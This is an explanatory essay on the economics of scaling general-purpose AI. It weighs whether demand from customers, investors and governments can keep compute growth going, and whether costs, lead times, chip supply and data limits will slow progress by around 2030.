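# Does progress toward general-purpose AI depend on demand, and will the pace of scaling last?

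## How money, computing power and capability are linked

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task. The models behind ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, can write prose, draft software and answer questions about physics, whereas a spam filter does only one job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, uses the term loosely, for any system that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Such systems are already on sale. In the strict sense, the term means a single system able to do most of the cognitive work people do, which AI companies tend to call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The dispute over who will pay for further progress, and for how long, is mainly about general-purpose AI in the strict sense.

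Developers make these systems by training them. A model is a large network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between the units, known as weights, determine what the model produces from the text or images it receives. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Running the finished model for a user, called inference, also takes computing power. Inference has lately taken more because reasoning systems work through a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which has brought large gains on hard problems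 in mathematics, software and science.

Compute is short for computing power. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power, data and money to train and run them. For most of the past decade, that has mainly meant larger training runs. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020.

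The growth is by a multiple each year, rather than a fixed amount, because equal gains in capability have needed equal multiples of resources. In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. For example, if going from 1 unit of compute to 10 gives one step of improvement, the next equal step takes 90 more units, and the one after that takes 900. Altman's formula is a rule of thumb, and he relies on it to raise money, but Epoch AI's capability index fits the pattern, rising by a steady 14 points a year while training compute multiplied. How fast progress looks depends on the measure, since an index like this has no natural unit, and on some other measures capability has itself multiplied.

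### From payment to capability

Scaling AI starts with someone willing to pay for chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. Spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres is called capital expenditure, or capex. Epoch AI estimates that chips account for about half the cost of a large training run, and other hardware and energy for the rest. The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and one of that size takes about two years to build.

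A developer divides its chips among several uses. Some train the next model, some serve customers, and others run experiments that test new methods before the developer uses them in a full training run. In a scenario for 2027, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) allocates 35 percent of the leading company's compute to experiments and another 20 percent to producing artificial training data.

Experiments lead to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that better methods multiply the effect of a given amount of training compute by about 3.5 each year. They also assumed that the pace of this progress is limited by compute for experiments rather than by the supply of researchers. If they are right, money increases capability by paying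 for both larger training runs and the experiments that lead to better methods.

Better models attract more money, which in turn pays for more computing power. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." Her evidence is that OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. She believes that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue even faster. But the parallel growth doesn't show whether compute drove revenue or revenue drove compute, and Friar was making her own company's case.

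### Where the chain can break

Any of these links can fail. For example, funders may be unwilling to invest. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

The supply of chips may also limit what money can buy. Dean expected the industry's output of AI chips to grow by a factor of only about 1.65 a year through 2027, not counting improvements in the chips themselves. He attributed this limit to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that connects memory to the processor. If a developer has more money than this growth can absorb, it may outbid a rival for chips without increasing the total supply.

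The supply of training data may also limit scaling. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text, and that images, video and audio might triple the data available for training. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, argues that natural text will run out much sooner than an older rule of thumb implied. It estimates that a very large model trained in 2026 could need 400 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can stretch the supply to some extent by training on the same text several times.

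Arguments about demand depend on whether better models bring in more money. A higher test score does not guarantee a sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests before release and worse in real conditions. The developer who paid for an advance also may not keep the revenue from it. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and gets much of the teacher's ability at low cost. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because somebody still has to train the teacher, but a rival who uses it can charge less than the developer who trained the teacher.

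Much of the chain would be redundant if there were a software feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up AI research enough to sustain progress without matching growth in compute. The standard objection is that new methods need compute-heavy experiments, so a fixed stock of chips would soon hold the research back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, finds the objection unconvincing. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no such loop, and they acknowledge that this assumption is open to challenge.

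AI models already help produce small savings in the cost of running AI. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the company's own models, helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent. That saving is useful, but it is far from enough to let research continue without more chips.

### Three kinds of demand

Writers who disagree about whether there is "demand" for AI often have different payers in mind.

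Customer demand is what users and firms currently pay for AI services, such as the subscriptions and usage fees that OpenAI collects. OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses. Companies often report this demand as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A firm that took in $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $6 billion over the whole year.

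Investor demand is willingness to fund AI development in expectation of later returns. People who buy shares in a loss-making AI company are one source of it. Altman is addressing such investors when he argues that each further step in intelligence is worth so much more than the last that he sees no reason for investment to stop growing. A large technology company can also act as its own investor, using earnings from its other businesses to build data centres. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, then shows how much more it can spend before it must borrow or cut back.

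Strategic demand is willingness to fund AI for power, security or conviction, whatever the commercial return. The clearest example would be a government paying for data centres to keep a rival state from getting ahead. Companies appeal to the same motive. Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI's Sarah Friar on the investment needed to advance AI* describes how Friar set out the investment needed to give the United States an edge in the AI race. Because OpenAI stands to gain from such investment, her remarks are weak evidence that any government will pay.

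Demand for more capable AI can differ between customers, investors and governments. Customers may be content with last year's model while investors fund next year's, and a defence ministry might keep paying for development after both had lost interest. Weak demand from subscribers therefore wouldn't show that nobody wants general AI.

### Spending and price-performance

How much compute a budget buys depends on price-performance, meaning how much computing power a dollar buys. It follows that

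growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance,

where each growth figure is a multiple. Take an invented laboratory that spends $100 million on a training run this year. Next year it spends $300 million, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing. Its training compute rises 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times. If its backers hold the budget at $100 million, compute still rises, but only 1.5 times. If they cut it by a third, the cut cancels the improvement in chips and the new run is no larger than the old one.

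The real figures roughly fit the identity. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the measured factor of 5 for training compute. The match is partly luck, because the compute series starts in 2020 and the chip series in 2023. On these figures, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, where multiples add up. If budgets froze, better chips alone would take about four years to deliver the fivefold rise that now takes one. Epoch AI also finds that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

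Price-performance improves less steadily than an annual average suggests. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The measure also relies on the peak performance listed on each chip's specification sheet, and real workloads can fall well short of that.

A developer can also raise training compute by running the chips it already has for longer. This still counts as spending in the identity, because a longer run ties up expensive equipment for more months. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects runs to reach their economic limit of around nine months in about 2027. After that, developers would have to buy or rent chips faster than before to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

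### What a doubling time can and cannot tell

The doubling time of a steadily growing quantity is how long it takes to double. A quantity that grows fivefold each year doubles every 5.2 months. The best-known doubling time in AI is that of the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, a model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

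The time horizon of AI models on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, and Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. The trend over time therefore can't show whether progress came from spending or from ideas that would have arrived anyway. Data from several years in which spending slowed would help separate the two.

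Two claims about the future sound alike because both treat progress as a series of steps, each some multiple larger than the last. The first is that the doubling will continue because it has continued so far. This claim assumes that each step takes as long as the one before, and its only support is the past record. The second is that lead time grows with each step. Lead time is the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and having a product that shows whether the investment paid off.

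Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, because larger sums run into slower kinds of construction:

| Investment in compute | What the developer must do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
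| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Individual projects can beat these times. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Longer lead times slow scaling only if funders wait for the results of one step before paying for the next. Epoch AI expects them to wait, because returns are uncertain and a failed thousandfold scale-up would be ruinous. If they order early instead, projects can overlap and scaling can continue at its old pace. OpenAI seems to do some of both. Friar writes that securing compute requires commitments years in advance, but also that the company releases capital in stages, as it sees signs of real demand.

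### Two questions and five views

Would progress toward general AI go on without customers, investors or governments willing to pay for it? And can the present pace of scaling last, given what each further round costs? People who have thought about these questions hold five main views, some of them compatible with one another:

- Demand will keep scaling going, because more capable AI is worth so much that the money for the next round will keep arriving.
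- The pace will fall by about 2030, as costs, lead times and shortages catch up with the people paying.
- Buyers will not want general-purpose AI, because cheaper systems built for particular jobs will serve them better.
- Somebody will pursue general AI whoever pays, for the sake of power, security or conviction.
- Societies could choose to give general AI up, even with the money and the means to build it.

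## The view that demand will keep scaling going

People who expect demand to keep scaling going usually start with measurements of AI progress. They then point out that well-informed people have predicted before that scaling would soon become unaffordable, but developers kept spending. To explain why anyone would pay, they cite the size of the potential market. Sellers of a machine that could do most cognitive work would compete for the wages of the world's workers, a market far larger than the one for software.

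### The record so far

The measurement they cite most is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the organisation updates as it tests new systems, draws on over a hundred software tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, picked out these points from the series:

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50 percent success |
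|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, which made the other four.

How fast the time horizon doubles depends on which years one counts. METR's peer-reviewed paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, puts the doubling time since 2019 at seven months, or growth by a factor of 3.3 a year, and notes that the trend might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026 METR revised its task set and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or a factor of about 17 a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or a factor of eight a year.

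The most recent estimates are also the least precise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had few failures from which to estimate its upper limit. If the estimate of 12 hours is right, the time horizon doubled every 3.4 months after o1; if the true figure is 5 hours, it doubled about every five months. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026. METR warned that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours with the tasks it then had.

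METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), also says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

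Doubling the length of a task may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the climb from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive than it looks on METR's chart. It doesn't account for the faster climb since o1, because nearly all of that climb lies above 30 minutes.

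The Epoch Capabilities Index is a useful check because it combines scores from many tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, and the index shows no slowdown since.

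Both measures still rely on tests that someone can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than that trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but the comparison matters for arguments about demand because customers pay for help with real work.

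### Earlier predictions that scaling would become unaffordable

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford this growth. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the amount of computing a dollar could buy took 4 to 12 years to grow tenfold. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

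Carey put the cost of the largest experiment up to that time, DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. He supposed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. That is 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, or 3.3 tenfold increases, which would take about 3.7 to 4.6 years if the trend continued. For the American government he assumed a ceiling of $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that in five to six years.

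So companies would drop out in 2022 or early 2023, and the government by 2024. Much cheaper specialised chips might delay this by three or four years. Carey called these dates upper bounds because the trend could stop earlier if AI proved less useful than people hoped.

*AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, repeated the exercise with later data and a doubling time of 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser calculated that the cost of training a single leading model would pass the GDP of the United States in June 2026 if computing got no cheaper. If the computing power that a dollar bought doubled every four years, the date moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, only to May 2027.

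They also estimated that about 35 million AI processors reached data centres each year, and that by December 2025 the trend would require one model to occupy every processor in every data centre for three years. Even if they had undercounted the chips tenfold, that date would be only a year later. With growth this fast, large errors in the starting figures hardly change the date, which depends almost entirely on whether the growth rate holds.

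The growth rate that Carey started from did not hold. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, roughly half the multiple Carey used. No model costs anything close to a country's GDP. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power for everything they did.

These forecasts were partly right. Carey and CSET both correctly argued that a particular growth rate could not last. CSET noted that GPT-3, released in 2020, already fell below the curve, and expected growth to slow rather than end abruptly. The optimists did no better on this point. In 2018, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for another five years.

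CSET wrongly expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, with developers adapting existing models to particular products. Instead, developers kept building larger models. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that.

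Supporters of the demand view can fairly object to how Carey set his ceiling. He used companies' research spending in 2017 as a guide to the most they could ever spend on one experiment. But budgets depend on what companies expect to earn, and those expectations rose. The comparison with capital expenditure in 2025 is rough, because that money buys equipment for serving customers as well as for training models, and the equipment lasts for several years. Still, anyone who had treated the 2017 research budgets as a limit on total AI spending would have been badly wrong.

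Even the slower growth that replaced the old trend would lead to very high costs. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year from 2016 to 2023. If that rate continued, a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion by 2035, which the article calls implausible. The cost would pass Carey's $20 billion in about 2029, or about 2028 at Epoch AI's newer figure of 3.5 a year. The record of early predictions is therefore a reason to distrust any fixed ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

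### What general AI would be worth

Employers worldwide pay workers around $50 trillion a year, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). An AI system that did 1 percent of that work at the same price would bring in $500 billion a year, more than the five firms' entire capital expenditure in 2025. This is why supporters think partial automation could repay very large investments. But if competition forced the price down to a tenth of the wage, the same work would bring in only $50 billion a year.

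Large investments suggest that some companies already expect a prize of this kind. Wachter and Wachter calculated that a boom would have to raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7 to account for the investment that the five firms are projected to make through 2027. They write that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with the spending. The calculation shows how large a boom companies would have to expect for the spending to make sense, but it is not evidence that the boom will happen.

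Epoch AI has tried to calculate how much spending the prize could justify. Its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), simulates the world economy as AI takes over more tasks. Users supply the main assumptions, such as how much compute full automation would require, how well research improves chips and algorithms, and how costly it is to build capacity quickly. The model then links three calculations:

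- Investment in chips, data centres and research produces effective compute, meaning physical computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
- Digital workers, human workers and capital together produce the economy's output, part of which goes back into AI.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of technical progress. A better chip design helps only those who buy new chips, whereas better software improves every chip already installed.

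In GATE, an imaginary planner, rather than companies competing for customers, decides how much of each year's output people consume and how much goes into AI or other capital. The planner maximizes a typical household's total consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. In the default version, the planner knows what each investment will achieve. It therefore spends heavily on AI long before AI produces much, because bringing automation forward by a year is worth so much.

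On the default settings, the best investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. Growth passes 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks, even though GATE allows for bottlenecks, in which the tasks AI can't yet do limit the value of those it can. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, concluded more generally that investment in computing might exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time.

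Andrei Potlogea, an economist who worked on GATE, and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, question the $25 trillion figure and ask why nobody is investing that much if it is right. When they accounted for AI developers capturing only part of the benefit of their research, the model's initial investment barely changed. Adding uncertainty about how much work AI will ever automate lowered it to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual investment. They concede that GATE may be wrong in important ways that investors can see. They also regard its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 as extremely unlikely.

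Some of the likely errors come from the model's assumptions. GATE treats software as a perfect substitute for human labour in every task, although many jobs would also need robots. Epoch AI acknowledges that this assumption leads to unrealistic predictions. The model also leaves out the supply of training data. Potlogea and Ho still think the results give some reason to believe the world invests too little in AI. They recommend using GATE for its qualitative lessons rather than its numbers.

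Another problem with using GATE to predict demand is that its planner counts every gain to households as a return on the investment, while a company can count only what its customers pay. The technical paper explains that using a planner avoids arbitrary choices about how AI markets work. This simplification is reasonable for studying growth, but it means that GATE can't show whether a developer would earn back the cost of its next model.

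### Whether general AI would stay scarce

The share of the wage bill a developer could collect depends partly on whether AI labour would be scarce or cheap. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a package of chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious human adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills. He finds that two well-supported economic principles lead to opposite predictions about the package's price.

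One principle is that the amount of work to be done is not fixed. When a population grows, people find new productive things to do, and labour keeps its value. If this held for AI workers, demand for them would keep growing and their price would stay high. The other principle is that when a manufactured good is in short supply, firms make more of it. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, their price would rise for a while, then fall as firms built more factories. Larger production and further research might even push the price below where it started. AI workers are manufactured too, so any shortage would encourage firms to make more of them.

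Byrnes thinks both processes would run at once. There would be large profits in making more AI labour whenever it was expensive, and in finding new uses for it whenever it was cheap. The price at any moment would depend on whether supply or demand was growing faster, and he declines to say in the essay which would. Both would keep growing, so he concludes that the economy would grow by much more than 100 percent a year. This conflicts with a third principle, that economies do not grow that fast. He calls this a trilemma because an economist can't consistently hold all three principles.

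Part of Byrnes's argument supports the demand view: high demand for chips and electricity would bring more of both, so a shortage need not stop scaling for good. He accepts that sock factories take time to build, and chip factories take much longer. His argument also assumes free markets and an AI that can already do the work of an able adult. He says little about who would pay to develop such an AI.

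Cheap supply may even make that harder. Byrnes guesses that the computing for an AI better than any human would cost well under $0.10 an hour. Suppose it replaced a worker paid $20 an hour and competition brought the price down to $0.10. The seller would need to sell 200 hours of AI labour to earn what the employer used to pay for one hour of human work. That might happen if there is as much useful work as Byrnes's first principle suggests. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, so sellers already need very fast growth in use to keep their revenue rising.

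### The loop, and whether the trend has a cause

This view rests on the loop Friar describes at OpenAI, in which better models raise revenue and revenue pays for better models. Dean's forecast for the leading AI company uses the same idea, with revenue and costs both growing about threefold a year through 2027. GATE models the loop for the whole economy, with extra output in place of company revenue.

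For the loop to pay for itself, revenue has to grow as fast as the cost of each round. Suppose a company earns $1 billion and spends all of it on a new model. If costs triple each year and revenue only doubles, it needs $1 billion from outside in the second year, $5 billion in the third and $19 billion in the fourth. Investors can cover the gap for a while if they expect revenue to catch up. They would also have less to cover if AI made research cheaper. METR published a heavily redacted study in November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America.

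Critics of trend-based forecasts object that a trend is not a cause, and that spending more doesn't guarantee better results. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a reply to readings of the 2018 compute trend, gives the example of drug research, where spending has grown exponentially and tools have become far more powerful, yet new drugs have kept arriving at a steady rate.

A discussion between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, shows why the cause of progress matters. Barnett observed that AI had mastered game playing, then language, then mathematical reasoning in about ten years. He suggested that general AI might be 10 to 15 years away if only three or four such areas remained. Erdil replied, and Barnett accepted, that computing power had grown about a billionfold over those years and that nobody could repeat this in the next decade.

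The loop is the demand view's best answer to this objection. It gives a reason to expect the trend to continue, but only as long as better models bring in enough money to keep funders interested. Evidence of this kind helped persuade Erdil. He had expected the leading companies to need about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by 2025 he thought they would do it by 2028 or 2029. He found this more informative than the models' progress in mathematics. Even so, he and Barnett agreed that compute could not keep growing at its current rate for more than about ten years.

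Some of the work supporting this view relies on the trend, and some on the loop. METR's published doubling times describe the trend but don't address who will pay for it to continue. Forecasters who extend METR's line into the future rely on the trend alone, unless they add a reason for the funding to continue. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* takes the current pace as a sign that general AI may be about three years away, but expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, accounts for a large share of compute spending. Altman, Friar and Dean rely on the loop, as do Potlogea and Ho, though the latter two are less sure of the numbers. Their case could survive a few disappointing test results if customers kept paying more each year, but stalled revenue would seriously weaken it, even if test results kept improving.

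## The view that the pace will fall by about 2030

People who expect a slowdown by about 2030 mostly accept that progress has been fast, but they doubt that the inputs can keep growing so quickly. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov expects money to run short. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI point to the growing delay between paying for computing capacity and learning what it earns. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that each gain in capability costs far more than the last, and that users as well as developers will have to pay for it.

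### What happens when budgets stop growing

Nesov compares the largest training systems of different years. A training system here means all the chips a developer uses to train a single model, plus the buildings and equipment around them.

| Year | System | Computing power (FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | Not estimated |
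| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips, the scale used for GPT-4.5 | 10²⁰ | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | Not estimated | $770 billion |

Computing power rises about 160-fold between the 2022 and 2026 systems, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. The cost grows by a factor of 2.35 a year between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, it would reach about $140 billion in 2028 and about $770 billion in 2030.

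Nesov calls a $140 billion system borderline plausible, but he thinks a $770 billion one probably can't happen unless AI has become much more capable by then. He compares AI companies to today's technology giants, which earn on the order of $100 billion a year by selling something mildly useful to almost everyone. If AI stays about as useful as it was in 2025, the winning AI companies might earn a similar amount, too little to buy a system costing several times their yearly income. If AI gets much better, it makes more sense to compare their income to some share of the world's wages, which would raise the limit on what they could spend.

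If budgets stopped growing, growth in compute would slow from a factor of 3.55 a year to the rate at which price-performance improves. Nesov puts that rate at a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to Epoch AI's older estimate of 1.39.

Growth of 3.55 times a year from 2022 to 2028 multiplies compute by about 2,000. At 1.4 times a year, the same gain would take between 22 and 23 years (ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4), so the second 2,000-fold gain would arrive in about 2050. At 1.49 times a year, Epoch AI's newer estimate of price-performance growth, it would take 19 years.

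Nesov's forecast assumes that AI produces no transformative commercial success before the money runs short, and that nobody finds a new way to turn compute into capability. He doesn't particularly expect both assumptions to hold, but he can't confidently rule it out.

### What developers had built by late 2026

Nesov expected the largest sites to need about a gigawatt of power in 2026, and he was right. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts in November, xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824. Abilene may have run late. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, two of its eight buildings were running in March and the rest were due by the middle of the year, bringing the total to about 1,200 megawatts. Epoch AI counts only power for computing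 equipment, so cooling may account for part of the gap between 824 and 1,200.

The growth rate has also held up. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. That is a little below 3.55, but it matches the growth rate from 2024 to 2026 in Nesov's own figures.

His cost estimates look low, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, well above his estimate for Abilene. If the 2026 system cost $38 billion and costs kept growing at his rate, the 2028 system would cost about $210 billion. Budgets would then become a problem sooner than he calculated.

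The 2028 projection looks harder to meet. Nesov's system for that year would have the computing power of about 15 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site in the last quarter of 2028, about a third of that. If computing power grows 3.55 times a year, a system of that size would be about ten months behind schedule. A developer could narrow the gap by training one model across several sites.

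Nesov suspected as much in 2025. He thought the largest site in 2028 was more likely to be 2 gigawatts than 5, because too few companies were talking about 5-gigawatt sites, which he expected only between 2029 and 2031. Plans have since grown much bigger. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reported an August agreement for a 10-gigawatt campus. The lease shows what OpenAI wants to build, but the date when the chips start running matters more for Nesov's forecast.

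### Replies to the calculation

One reader argued beneath Nesov's essay that Nvidia's profit margin would mostly disappear as competitors caught up, making data centres 30 to 60 percent cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60 percent saving equals only 2.8 years of growth at 1.4 times a year. A saving before 2030 would also make the fast period faster and the later slowdown more noticeable.

Another reader started from the supply of chips instead of budgets. He expected chip output to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year over the long run and the chips themselves to improve by a factor of 1.2 a year, for a combined factor of 1.56. Nesov reached a similar figure from the history of the dot-com boom. The largest projects of 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year. If AI budgets grew about as slowly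 after 2028, the second 2,000-fold gain would come in about 2045. Nesov expected a painful bust in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base.

The size of the slowdown also depends on whether chips keep improving. One commenter pointed out that chip makers pay for research out of sales, so flat sales might keep research budgets flat and slow improvement. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse. He used 1.4 because the trend has lasted for decades, and he didn't claim to know what would sustain it.

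Spending could stall before 2030 without any visible slowdown in new models by then. A reader who accepted most of the argument thought that if growth in compute slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers take a while to learn how to use a much larger system, and researchers can keep finding better methods on their existing chips for some time. He guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

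### Waiting longer for results

Edelman and Ho think lengthening lead times could slow scaling even while investors remain willing to pay. They base their estimates on individual projects. Meta took six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. The developer of the Abilene campus planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after starting construction, while Meta expected its Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four or five years. Chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive and must then be installed. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC took about three years to build a new factory in Arizona, not counting permits.

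Epoch AI's rule is that lead times grow by a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Edelman and Ho apply this rule to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. They calculate that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030 if the existing trend continued, but only in about 2035 with the longer lead times.

The rule does not seem to produce that date. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps. Starting in mid-2025, growth at 2.2 a year takes 5.3 years, and the rule then adds a delay:

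| Assumption | Date of a trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|
| No added delay | Late 2030 |
| Eight months of delay for each tenfold step | About the start of 2032 |
| One year of delay for each tenfold step | Second half of 2032 |
| Each tenfold step takes a year longer than the one before | Mid-2033 |
| Date given by Edelman and Ho | About 2035 |

The table includes a row for eight months because Edelman and Ho mention that figure later in the same post. To arrive at 2035, they would need a delay of more than two years for each tenfold step, so they may have made a further, unstated assumption. Under the rule they state, the delay is one to three years, a much milder slowdown than five years.

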